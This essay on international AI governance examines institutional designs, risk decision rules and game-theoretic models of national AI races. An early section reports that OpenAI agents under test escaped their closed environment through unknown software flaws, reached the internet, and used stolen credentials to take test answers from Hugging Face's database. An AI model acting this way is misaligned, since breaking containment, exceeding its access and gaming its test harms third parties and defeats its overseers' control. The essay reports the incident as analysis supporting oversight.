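# Can an international body for AI put the safety of humanity above national interests?

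## What would it mean for an international body to put humanity's safety first?

An international body for artificial intelligence would be an organisation founded by states with some role in overseeing frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Researchers have outlined such bodies for several years, and in September 2026 the leaders of Finland and Norway called for one in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Some outlines describe a panel of scientists that writes reports, while others describe an agency whose inspectors enter data centres.

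An international body for AI would depend on states that compete with one another. They would create it, staff it, fund it and decide whether to obey it. Each has a national interest, meaning what its government takes to be good for the country's security, power and wealth. A body that put humanity first would have to rank collective safety above those interests. Collective safety means protecting people everywhere from harms that no state can keep within its borders, such as loss of human control over AI. The ranking matters only when collective safety and national interests conflict, which is when governments have the most reason to resist it.

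### Why AI safety crosses borders

In July 2026, AI agents built by the American company OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is an AI system that carries out long series of actions on its own. Nobody at OpenAI had chosen Hugging Face as a target. According to OpenAI (2026), the company was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, and had made them less likely to refuse such work for the test. The test ran in a closed environment, where the models had no direct internet access, only a channel for installing software through an internal server.

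The models found a previously unknown flaw in that server. They moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with internet access, and inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test. They then used stolen credentials and more previously unknown flaws to take the answers from Hugging Face's production database. They also used accounts on four other services.

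Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, five days before OpenAI's statement. Its logs held more than 17,000 events from the attack, but the company still did not know whose model was behind them. It found no evidence of tampering with its public models, so the damage was modest. But no step in the attack depended on which country the servers were in. Two months later, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics, as the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) recounts.

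People disagree about what went wrong in the OpenAI-Hugging Face hack. OpenAI called it an unprecedented cyber incident. *How the OpenAI-Hugging Face Hack May Affect the Geopolitics of AI Governance* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that many observers saw this wording as an attempt to shift blame from the executives and engineers who set up the test to the AI itself. If the critics are right, the case for international oversight is stronger, because regulators can do something about how a company runs its tests. The American government is best placed to do this, but people in Australia and everywhere else bear part of the risk and have no say in the rules.

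*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) bases its case for international bodies largely on what economists call externalities, costs that fall on outsiders. (Its authors came from universities and from Google DeepMind and OpenAI, two of the companies such a body would oversee.) AI products and the effects of accidents and misuse cross borders, so a state with strict rules may still fail to protect its own population. The paper adds that states may regulate AI too lightly because they stand to gain so much geopolitically from developing it quickly. National competitiveness was already being used as an argument against AI regulation when the paper was written.

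Some AI problems don't need a world body. *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Friederike Schüür of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research institute, who thinks governments should handle problems at national level where they can. She thinks the UN should concentrate on problems that spill across borders, and gives monitoring AI incidents as an example. The Hugging Face break-in fits her description well, but biased hiring software used by one country's firms is mostly a national problem.

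### How states share authority

Most international organisations are intergovernmental, meaning that the member states make the decisions and a state that disagrees can often block a decision or stay outside it. A supranational body can bind a member state to a decision it did not agree to. One organisation can work both ways, as the European Union does. Its governments can outvote a member on most single market rules but generally need unanimity on foreign policy.

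Sovereignty explains why the intergovernmental form is so common. A sovereign state has the final say over what happens on its territory, and in principle answers to no higher authority that it has not accepted. States do hand over parts of that authority, which is called delegation, but they usually set limits and keep a way to take it back, such as a narrow mandate, a budget that members must renew, or a right to withdraw. A secretariat of permanent staff then does the daily work, and their duty is to the organisation, not to their home governments.

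A government will join an international AI body more readily if it can leave, but it will most want to leave when the body rules against it. If members cannot withdraw, the states with frontier developers may never join.

A supranational body can have the power to overrule a member without being impartial. Under the same voting rule, ten governments might outvote an eleventh to protect everyone or to slow down a competitor.

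In AI policy, sovereignty has also taken on a more material sense. States are spending heavily on "sovereign AI", which means national compute (the capacity to train and run AI systems), models trained at home, and their own regulatory regimes. ICT4Peace's *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (2026) examines whether this makes international coordination harder, and notes that many observers fear it does. The worry seems reasonable, because a government that has just paid for its own data centres to avoid depending on others has a new reason to keep outsiders from deciding what runs in them.

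### The kinds of body on offer

Ho and colleagues listed eight tasks an international body might take on for AI, from supporting safety research to controlling inputs such as computing hardware, and grouped them into four model institutions. Later proposals mostly fall into similar groups, though it helps to divide them slightly differently, into scientific panels, standard-setters, inspectorates and joint laboratories.

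A scientific panel assesses evidence and leaves decisions to governments. Ho and colleagues propose one called the Commission on Frontier AI, modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for the world's governments. The UN has had a panel for AI since 2025. Its 40 experts serve in a personal capacity, and its role is scientific, not regulatory, according to *AI explained* from the UN's regional information centre (UNRIC). A panel limits national sovereignty very little, but governments can still put pressure on it. At the IPCC, government representatives and scientists approve key documents line by line, but every change must agree with the underlying scientific report. Ho and colleagues doubt that this safeguard would work as well for AI. A recent IPCC assessment drew on 14,000 scientific papers, and there was much less research on the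 risks of advanced AI when they wrote, so an AI panel would have less settled science to help it resist political pressure.

Standard-setters write common rules that states then adopt in their own law. The usual model is the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). According to Ho and colleagues, its standards have force because states keep flights from uncertified jurisdictions out of their airspace. For AI, governments could similarly restrict imports from countries that lack certification. But international standards take a long time to negotiate, and a model that counted as frontier when the talks opened may be outdated and widely available a year later.

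An inspectorate checks what states and companies do. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared the institution he was proposing to one such body, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which oversees nuclear safety and non-proliferation, as Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reported. Ho and colleagues treat inspection as an optional task of the standard-setter, which they call an Advanced AI Governance Organization, rather than the work of a separate institution. They order the options by how intrusive they are. In the least intrusive, states report on themselves, as under the Paris Agreement on climate. In a more intrusive option, outsiders review whether a state has adopted and enforces the right rules. In the most intrusive, inspectors look for large data centres and visit them. Agreement is harder to reach on the more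 intrusive options.

In a joint laboratory, several states do the technical work together. Ho and colleagues describe two versions. Their AI Safety Project would gather researchers to work on safety, on the model of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Their Frontier AI Collaborative would develop or buy advanced systems and share them with countries that lack them. A memo from Uppsala University (August 2026) proposed that mid-sized economies pool compute, energy, talent and data to build competitive frontier models. It argues mainly that a country that relies on foreign AI is exposed to whichever state controls it. Reducing this dependence is a national interest, even when several nations share it. Such a laboratory might also make collective safety harder to protect, because it adds another frontier developer. Ho and colleagues see a related danger in their Collaborative, since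 it would be hard to spread the benefits of powerful general-purpose systems without also spreading some of their dangerous abilities.

### Three meanings of "first"

If the charter of an international AI body says that humanity's safety comes first, that phrase could commit member states to at least three different rules.

An international body could follow an absolute rule and refuse anything that adds to the risk of a global catastrophe, whatever the benefit. It could instead set a ceiling on risk and allow any policy that stays below it. Or it could use a weighted sum, adding up expected gains and losses and counting safety as one item with a chosen weight.

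An example shows how far apart the ceiling and the sum are. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured anything like them. In this example, the ceiling on risk is 1 in 10,000, and every life counts equally in the sum. An AI system for medical research would save 100,000 lives but add a 1 in 100,000 chance of an accident that kills all 8 billion people alive, which is an expected loss of 80,000 lives. A second team of experts puts the chance at 1 in 50,000, which makes the expected loss 160,000.

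| Added risk of catastrophe | Expected loss | Lives saved | Absolute rule | Ceiling of 1 in 10,000 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 80,000 | 100,000 | Forbids | Allows | Allows, by 20,000 lives |
| 1 in 50,000 | 160,000 | 100,000 | Forbids | Allows | Forbids, by 60,000 lives |

In general, the body would allow a system when B > w × p × N, where B is the number of lives saved, p the added probability of catastrophe, N the number of people who would die in it, and w the weight on catastrophic deaths. With w at 1, it would allow the system only if the added risk were below 1 in 80,000. If it counted a death in a catastrophe as more than 1.25 times a life saved by medicine, it would forbid the system even on the lower estimate of the risk. A body that used a weight of 1 would count lives impartially, but it would not be giving safety priority in the ordinary sense.

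The ceiling takes no account of benefits. Under it, the body would approve a useless system with a risk of 1 in 11,000 and reject one that would save 2 million lives at a risk of 1 in 5,000, even though the expected loss of 1.6 million lives is smaller than the number saved. The rule has a practical advantage, though it may seem crude, because the body doesn't need to estimate benefits, which developers and their governments have a strong incentive to exaggerate. The body does have to decide whether the ceiling applies to each system or to all of them together, since ten systems that each carry an independent risk of 1 in 10,000 carry a combined risk of about 1 in 1,000.

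The absolute rule avoids these calculations, but in practice it comes close to a ban, because almost any new frontier system might add some risk. It can also be unclear how the rule applies. Ho and colleagues suggest that advanced AI could fix security flaws in critical infrastructure. A system that did so might lower one catastrophic risk while raising another, and officials would again have to estimate the risks.

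The sum also gives a different answer depending on whose deaths go into it, and here national interest enters the calculation directly. Take a country of 80 million people, one per cent of humanity. Its companies build the system, and all 100,000 people saved are its own citizens. If its government counts only its own dead, the expected loss at 1 in 100,000 is 800 lives, and the system remains worthwhile until the added risk reaches 1 in 800. Counting everyone, the limit was 1 in 80,000. So a government can be careful, well informed and devoted to its citizens, and still accept a hundred times as much risk as a body that counted everyone. (Whether people not yet born should count as well depends on who gets to define humanity's interest.)

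Two of these rules need probabilities that no one can currently supply. The UN's scientific panel warned in its preliminary report that AI is outpacing scientific understanding and that nothing guarantees it will not cause catastrophic harm (Business Standard, *Unchecked AI may pose catastrophic risks, warns UN panel preliminary report*, 2026). At that level of understanding, scientists cannot tell a risk of 1 in 100,000 from one of 1 in 50,000, yet the sum gives opposite answers for the two. A ceiling requires somewhat less precision, because experts need only agree on which side of it a system falls. Under either rule, whoever estimates the risk makes much of the decision.

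### Four tests

A charter can contain any of these rules and still have no effect. National and commercial interests can prevail at four points between assessing an AI system's risk and switching it off, and each point is a test of whether the body puts humanity's safety first.

The officials must judge independently. An analyst in the secretariat may have to choose between the two estimates in the table for a system built in a country that pays a large share of the budget. Because the evidence supports either number, the analyst could please that country without lying.

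The body must be able to decide against a powerful member. If the members decide by consensus, the government that hosts the developer can veto any decision, so the body can restrain that government only with its permission.

The body must be able to get the information it needs. OpenAI's own technical report showed that the company had missed several signs of models breaking out of their test environments before the Hugging Face break-in, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) dates those signs to weeks earlier. OpenAI invited two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to study the incident, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) noted that it asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. Their review therefore didn't cover the earlier weeks. An international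 body that depended on the same kind of invitation would see only what the company chose to show it. It would also need staff able to understand what they saw, and Tony Oweke, a former digital adviser to Kenya's UN mission, told Stokel-Walker that the companies are well ahead of governments and international bodies in expertise.

Finally, the members must comply. Nighat Dad, a former member of the UN's scientific panel, told Stokel-Walker that a few AI companies and the few governments that host them control the brakes. Even if a body had honest officials, a majority against the powerful member and all the facts it needed, the company running a training run and the government whose laws bind that company would still decide whether to stop it.

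## When do rival states gain from restraint?

A government will follow an international body's decision without pressure if the decision already suits it, so how much power the body needs depends on how often collective safety and national interest conflict. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can help determine this. An AI race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other side does, only under some estimates of how likely a catastrophe is and how much a state would lose in it. People who call the race unavoidable usually have this game in mind.

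### A race between two states

Suppose that two equally capable states develop frontier AI. Each can restrain itself, by testing its systems thoroughly and holding back those it can't control, or race, by skipping much of that work. Leading the field is worth V to a state. If both make the same choice they split V equally, and a lone racer takes all of it. With probability p there is a catastrophe, in which nobody enjoys the benefits of AI and each state suffers a loss L of its own. A state's expected payoff is then:

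(1 − p) × share × V − p × L

Let V be 100, and let p be 1% when neither state races, 5% when one does and 10% when both do. These numbers are illustrative, as are the values of L below. With L at 500, a catastrophe costs a state five times what leading is worth, and the payoffs work out as follows:

- Both restrain: 0.99 × 50 − 0.01 × 500 = 44.5 each
- Race alone: 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 500 = 70
- Restrain alone: 0.95 × 0 − 0.05 × 500 = −25
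- Both race: 0.90 × 50 − 0.10 × 500 = −5 each

Changing L, or the risk from a lone racer, gives three other games.

| Loss L | Risk with one racer | Both restrain | Race alone | Restrain alone | Both race | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5% | 44.5 | 70 | −25 | −5 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 1,000 | 5% | 39.5 | 45 | −50 | −55 | Chicken |
| 2,000 | 5% | 29.5 | −5 | −100 | −155 | Harmony |
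| 1,000 | 9% | 39.5 | 1 | −90 | −55 | Stag hunt |

In every row, a catastrophe is least likely when both states restrain themselves. Restraint is therefore always best for collective safety, but it is in the national interest in only some rows.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a state whose rival holds back gets 70 by racing and 44.5 by holding back. If the rival races, the state gets −5 by racing and −25 by holding back. So both race and get −5, although both could have had 44.5. Promises don't help much, because a state that expects its rival to keep a promise gains by breaking its own. Oye (1985) argued in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* that sovereign states can't guarantee they will keep their word because they can't cede ultimate control over their conduct. An international body would have to enforce the agreement. In this example, a penalty above 25.5 would be enough if the body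 punished every violation. If inspectors caught a racing state only half the time, the penalty would have to exceed 51, more than half the value of leading.

Sharing the benefits of AI would also change the payoffs. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation under the security dilemma*, showed that states are more likely to cooperate when they gain little by exploiting others and lose little by being exploited. Sharing would reduce both the gain and the loss. If a lone racer had to give the other state 27 of its payoff of 100, each state would do better by choosing restraint, whatever its rival did, but somebody would still have to enforce the transfer.

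Chicken is named after a contest in which two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses. With L at 1,000, a state does best to hold back if its rival races, because −50 is slightly better than −55, and to race if its rival holds back. Each state therefore wants to be the one that races. It has a reason to look as if it can't stop, for example by spending so much on data centres that it could hardly abandon them, but if both states do this, both race.

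In a game of chicken, an international body has to settle which state yields and what it gets in return. Both states might yield, since a state that races alone gains only 5.5 over mutual restraint, and a small penalty would cancel that. But agreeing on terms can be harder than enforcing them, and Fearon's *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998) treats the two as separate problems. An agreement that will last for decades gives each side more to lose by cheating, but also more reason to hold out for better terms before signing.

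When L is 2,000, the conflict disappears because a state does better by restraining itself even if it knows that its rival is racing. Game theorists call this a harmony game. The international body only has to supply information, because a government would race only if it underestimated the risk or its own loss.

The stag hunt gets its name from hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, while any of them can leave to catch a hare. In this version, most of the danger comes from the first racer. If the rival is already racing, a state that holds back lowers the risk only from 10% to 9% and gives up half the prize, so it races too. If the rival holds back, restraint is worth 39.5 and racing is worth 1. Both states want mutual restraint and will stick to it as long as each is confident that the other will too. The body therefore has to give each state credible evidence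 that its rival is holding back.

If the risk is 1% when neither state races, 5% when one does and 10% when both do, the two states are in a prisoner's dilemma when L is below 900, in chicken between 900 and about 1,140, and in harmony above that. If a lone racer raises the risk to 9% instead, the prisoner's dilemma ends at about 520 and is followed by a stag hunt up to 4,500. The type of game therefore depends heavily on how much danger the second racer adds. The first racer may create most of the danger if the main worry is that one careless developer loses control of one system, but the second could add about as much again if each developer might fail separately.

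In all these games, a 1% risk remains even when both states show restraint. That is a hundred times the ceiling of 1 in 10,000 in the earlier example, and L excludes everyone else's losses. Two rivals could therefore reach an agreement that suits them both but carries a risk that a body acting for everyone would reject.

### What rivals know about each other

Each of the two states above knows exactly how strong the other is. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) examines what happens when rivals don't know this. In its model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise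 causes a disaster.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When μ is high, skill matters more than cutting corners.

Armstrong and colleagues then looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing its own choice alone. In one case, n teams know nobody's capability, including their own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. It also raises the risk of disaster by ε in the 1/n of cases in which it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance at s = μ/(e × n). If that number is above 1, the teams choose full safety.

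The answer changes when teams know more. A team that knows only its own capability takes more risk the weaker it is. If everyone's capability is public, the strongest team always wins, but how safely it works depends on its lead. The leader cuts its safety just far enough that the runner-up would gain nothing by cutting further. For two teams with e = 1 and μ = 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

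| What the teams know | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% |
| Their own capability only | 33% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% |

Armstrong and colleagues found that ignorance of everyone's capability was always safest. The order of the other two cases can reverse when enmity is low and skill counts for little. The chance of disaster also depends on enmity (e) and the number of teams. With no information and two teams, halving e from 1 to 0.5 lowers the chance from 50% to zero when μ, the weight of skill, is 1. With e = 1 and μ = 2, increasing the number of teams from two to five raises it from zero to 60%.

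This result is awkward for an international body that hopes to calm a race by making it more transparent. If the body published each state's progress, a leader might learn that its rival was close behind and cut its tests short. But the result concerns knowledge of capability, and in a stag hunt each state needs to know whether its rival is taking precautions. Inspectors who could confirm precautions without revealing progress would reassure the states without speeding up the race. The two may be hard to separate in practice, and Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can hinder the trust an agreement needs.

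Real rivals probably have partial knowledge of each other's progress. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), which models companies rather than states, assumes that rivals can see a developer's internal progress only after a delay.

Armstrong and colleagues' model may also make racing look more attractive than it is. At e = 1, a team gets 0 from a disaster and 0 from coming second, so a disaster is no worse for it than losing the race. This is equivalent to setting L to zero in the two-state game.

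### Newer models of the race

In most models from the last two years, a catastrophe can be worse than losing the race, and several of these models produce a game other than a prisoner's dilemma. *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that pursue AI able to replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. Each country keeps to a baseline pace or accelerates. The first to build the AI receives a payoff of A, and the other receives B. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates has a chance x, below one half, of finishing first.

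A country then gains by accelerating against a baseline rival if (0.5 − x) × (A − B) is greater than c. With illustrative values of 100 for A, 20 for B and 0.25 for x, the left side is 20. If c is below 20, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, and if it is above 20, they are in a coordination game, in this case a stag hunt.

Chicken and harmony can't appear in this model because it assumes that one accelerating country is enough to bring the whole cost c. A second adds no danger, so a country whose rival accelerates always accelerates too. Abraham and colleagues list this assumption among the model's limits. It strongly affects the advice that follows, because it rules out the case where a careful state should hold back alone.

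*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post by a philosophy teacher, makes the same assumption and expresses the boundary as a probability. If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the race becomes a stag hunt once the risk passes 10%. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. The post concludes that a treaty would then need assurance more than enforcement. One reader replied that some people might value winning as highly as they fear doom, in which case the risk would have to pass 50%.

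Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, question whether a government can believe both that the prize is huge and that the danger is small. A state has most reason to race if it thinks superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage. But if that is true, they argue, the race itself raises the risk of war between great powers, of losing control of the AI and of damage to liberal democracy. In the two-state game, V, L and p would then tend to rise together, so it is harder to get a prisoner's dilemma just by assuming a very large V. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), add that states may overestimate what they would win, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also finds that existential risks that build up over time could create conditions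 for cooperation.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a race between states in which one may be ahead and superintelligence may be impossible to build. Each state either pauses, which is assumed to carry no risk, or races. A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control. The harm from losing control, C, is expressed as a multiple of the value of winning safely.

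Their formulas give two thresholds for a state that is level with its rival. If the winner takes everything and there is little uncertainty, the state will match a rival's pause once C exceeds about 1.6, but will pause while its rival races only once C exceeds about 8.9. Between those values, both states prefer a joint pause but will race if they distrust each other, as in a stag hunt. If coming second is still worth 30% of a safe win, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. If the winner still takes everything but their measure of uncertainty doubles, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2. A pause would therefore be easier to agree on if a body helped the loser keep a share of the benefits, and harder if states heard confident claims that superintelligence is within reach.

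When one state has a lead, it may pause while its rival keeps racing to overtake it. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time when both make the same choice. If there is little uncertainty and the winner takes everything, the leader pauses whatever its rival does once C passes about 1.4, but the laggard keeps racing until C passes about 3.6.

People seem to behave in a similar way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who had fallen behind were more inclined to choose unsafe development, and participants also responded to their opponent's last move. The game was idealised, so this is weak evidence about governments. Still, it suggests that an international body would have the most trouble with the state in second place, which negotiators could overlook if they focus on restraining the leader.

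Roussel and colleagues think that governments increasingly see losing control as costly, and point to open letters, opinion polls, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Britain's 2023 AI safety summit, and the national safety institutes that followed. I'd be cautious about

 reading too much into this, because in a stag hunt even a worried government races if it expects its rival to. Their paper is also a preprint without peer review, and two of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence.

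### When a rival's gain counts as a loss

So far we have assumed that each state cares only about its own payoff. Grieco (1988) argued in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* that this is wrong. No world government protects states, so they worry that a partner who gains more from an agreement could later use the extra strength against them. Political scientists call this a concern for relative gains. Grieco drew on Kenneth Waltz, who wrote that insecure states ask who will gain more, and that a state which gets two thirds of the benefit might use its surplus to damage or destroy the other.

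Grieco put the idea into a formula. If g is a state's own gain, h its partner's gain and k its sensitivity to the gap, the state values an agreement at:

U = g − k × (h − g)

Lieshout's *Neo-institutional realism* (1992) gives an example in which a state would gain 25 from an agreement and its partner would gain 60. The factor k is the weight the state gives to the gap of 35 between these gains. With k at 0.7, the agreement is worth 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5 to the state, which is just enough for the state to accept. With k at 0.8, it is worth −3, so the state rejects the agreement even though it would have gained 25.

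The same formula can turn the harmony game into a prisoner's dilemma without changing the likelihood or severity of the catastrophe. In the harmony game, a lone racer gets −5 and its rival −100, a gap of 95. A state that gives this gap weight k values racing alone at −5 + 95k and restraining alone at −100 − 95k. Mutual restraint stays at 29.5 because it creates no gap. Once k passes about 0.36, racing is better than restraint against a rival that holds back. Once k passes about 0.58, racing is better whatever the rival does, and the states are in a prisoner's dilemma.

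Duncan Snidal replied in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* that relative gains matter less than this suggests. He agreed that they impede cooperation between two states, but argued that they have much less effect if the game isn't already a prisoner's dilemma, and less still when there are more than two competitors. With several competitors, a state that falls behind one partner may gain on the others. The harmony game partly supports his argument, since it remains a harmony game for any k below 0.36.

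That second point may offer little comfort in AI. Roussel and colleagues model only two states, on the grounds that the necessary computing infrastructure and talent are so concentrated. More competitors would also bring the danger Armstrong and colleagues found, that more teams would cut corners to win. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, and notes that several belonged to people who dismissed safety concerns.

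Robert Powell, in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, traced states' concern about rivals gaining more than they do to the constraints states face, not to a fixed preference. On this view, states worry more about a rival's lead when the rival could turn it into a threat. An agreement that limited the military use of advanced AI might therefore make other agreements easier to reach, if states could trust it.

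Lieshout's own objection was that Grieco neglected what happens without an agreement. A state may resent an ally that gains far more from an alliance, but it will join if the alternative is certain destruction. Governments should therefore be less bothered by a lopsided agreement the closer they think they are to destruction.

States can also even out the gains with side-payments. Grieco notes that Norway found a proposed Nordic economic arrangement attractive partly because Sweden offered most of the money for a development bank that would support Norwegian industry. In a game of chicken, a similar payment could go to the state that yields.

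### Agreements that nobody enforces

Side-payments and penalties both need someone to enforce them. An alternative is a self-enforcing agreement, which each party keeps because breaking it would leave that party worse off. Fearon gives the example of two rivals that might leave each other's spy satellites alone because each knows the other could shoot back.

The economist Scott Barrett developed the theory for environmental treaties in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994). No third party can enforce these treaties, so countries can refuse to join, and members can leave. A country does best of all if the others cooperate and it doesn't. In one of Barrett's models, the terms, the number of members and the behaviour of outsiders all depend on one another, and a treaty lasts only if no member gains by leaving. In the other, countries interact repeatedly and punish those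 who cheat, but only with punishments they wouldn't later agree to call off.

That last condition rules out some obvious threats. Suppose two states play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly and agree that if either races, both will race forever. After a breach, each would get −5 a round, but could get 44.5 by forgiving and starting again. Both would want to forgive, and a state that foresees this has less reason to fear the threat.

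Both of Barrett's models suggest that when many countries share a resource, treaties achieve little beyond what those countries would do anyway. Countries had negotiated more than 140 environmental agreements by 1991, according to FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, but the number of treaties is a poor measure of how much they change. The prospects for a treaty on frontier AI look better in one respect, because few states lead its development and an agreement among them could cover most of the danger.

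Restraint may be harder to sustain in an AI race because the winner might end the game, leaving no next round in which to punish cheating. Abraham and colleagues account for this in a second version of their model, in which advanced AI may arrive in any round. Let q be the chance that it doesn't arrive in a given round, and T the net gain from accelerating alone if it does. Two countries that each commit to one strategy will keep to the baseline if, in each round before advanced AI arrives, they gain more than T × (1 − q)/q extra by doing so instead of accelerating. If T is 10, the extra gain must be just over 1 per round when q is 0.9, and more than 10 when q is 0.5. Agreements would therefore be easiest to keep while governments still think advanced AI is far away.

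Barrett (2008) argued in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that a treaty has to enforce participation as well as compliance, since a state can escape strict rules by never joining. Trade restrictions are one way to do this, and the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer used them, but Barrett warned that severe restrictions may lack credibility and legitimacy. He preferred to split the climate problem into separate but linked agreements. A similar split might work for AI, with one agreement on reporting incidents that serves every member and a separate, harder one on limiting development.

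### Different estimates, different games

These models mostly give both states the same estimates of the danger. Abraham and colleagues assume that all countries see the risks alike, and Roussel and colleagues leave differing beliefs for later work. Real governments have no agreed estimates. Roussel and colleagues report that median forecasts of human extinction from AI are often around 5%, while 38% to 51% of more than 2,700 researchers saw at least a 10% chance of disasters on a similar scale. L also depends partly on values, and a leader who faces an election in two years may give it less weight than a planner who thinks in decades.

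Even a small disagreement about risk can lead both states to race. Suppose two states, North and South, both put L at 1,000, but North thinks that a lone racer raises the risk to 5% and South thinks 9%. North therefore believes that it is playing chicken and that South will hold back if North commits to racing first. South believes that it is in a stag hunt. Once North races, South expects −90 from holding back and −55 from racing, so it races too. Both get −55 because North assumed that South shared its estimate, even though neither state made a mistake in its own calculations.

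If they disagree about L instead, the more worried state can lose out. Suppose North puts L at 500 and South puts it at 2,000, and the risk from a lone racer is 5%. North then races and South restrains itself, regardless of what the other does. South would gain a great deal by convincing North that a catastrophe would be worse than North thinks. But North has reason to discount the warning, because South would benefit from North's restraint whether or not the warning was true. For the same reason, what Washington and Beijing say about the race is poor evidence of which game each thinks it is in.

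Abraham and colleagues conclude that the incentives will favour acceleration until states can coordinate based on common knowledge of the risks, meaning that each state knows them and knows that its rival does too. An international panel that both states trusted might establish this common knowledge more credibly than either state could. But its estimate wouldn't necessarily bring them closer to restraint. If the panel persuaded South that L was only 500, South would start racing too, and the two states would need a body that could enforce an agreement.

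## What have governments said they would accept, and what exists already?

Governments' statements about the dangers of AI are a poor guide to what they believe. The agreements they are willing to sign show how much outside authority they will accept, which was very little as of the end of November 2026. Leaders from 20 countries had asked UN members to explore creating an international institution for frontier AI, but the United States had rejected the idea. China wanted the UN to lead on AI governance, but its main demand was wider access to the technology. The two countries had agreed to warn each other about serious AI incidents. No existing AI body can overrule a member.

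AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches at the UN General Assembly's general debate in September, according to the Center on International Cooperation. Only five delegations had mentioned it four years earlier.

### The Finnish-Norwegian call

Finland and Norway released their *Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* on 21 September, as leaders arrived in New York for the Assembly. It had 22 first signatories, made up of leaders or foreign ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission. In the text that the President of the Republic of Finland published, they make three demands:

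- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols. These would include mandatory testing before release, and evaluation by independent experts with enough access to judge the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards and share reports of serious incidents. They should also make sure that every region has access to scientific expertise and to evaluations it can trust.
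- UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and explore creating an international institution. It would set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross capability thresholds.

A capability threshold is a level of AI ability that triggers a set response. For example, if states chose as their threshold a model that can break into a well-defended network without human help, the institution would call a meeting when tests showed that a company had built one. The signatories don't ask for the meeting to have any power to stop the company. "Enable verification" is similarly cautious, since it could mean sending inspectors or only publishing an optional method for governments to use. So even the governments that most want an institution have not yet asked for one that could overrule a member.

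The first demand also has a gap. It calls for mandatory testing by companies, but a company can't make a test mandatory for its competitors. Only governments can do that, and the demand on them is for common standards and transparency, not mandatory testing.

The loose wording probably helped to attract a very mixed group of signatories, including the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and Kazakhstan, and the foreign ministers of Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Most of these countries are middle powers, which have influence but no leading frontier developers of their own. They would suffer from a catastrophe as much as anyone, and they have little chance of winning the AI race, so they would give up less by accepting restraint than the United States or China would. They want access to AI's benefits in return, and the call says that oversight must not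 widen the gap between countries in that access.

The first list did not include the United States, China, Britain or France, but it stayed open to other leaders. France was still interested in the subject, since it was preparing a Security Council meeting on it and later gathered signatures for its own declaration.

### Why the United States refuses

On 23 September, the Security Council held its first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, such as loss of human control. The French foreign minister chaired it. The Council's job is to maintain international peace and security, so France had to explain why AI belonged there. According to the Center on International Cooperation, France argued that AI makes expertise in cyber, biological and chemical fields easier to obtain, including for people who want to cause harm.

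Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said that AI's rapid progress was no reason to pause its development or constrain it with new global structures, according to dpa-AFX. He accepted international dialogue, provided it didn't drift towards global governance.

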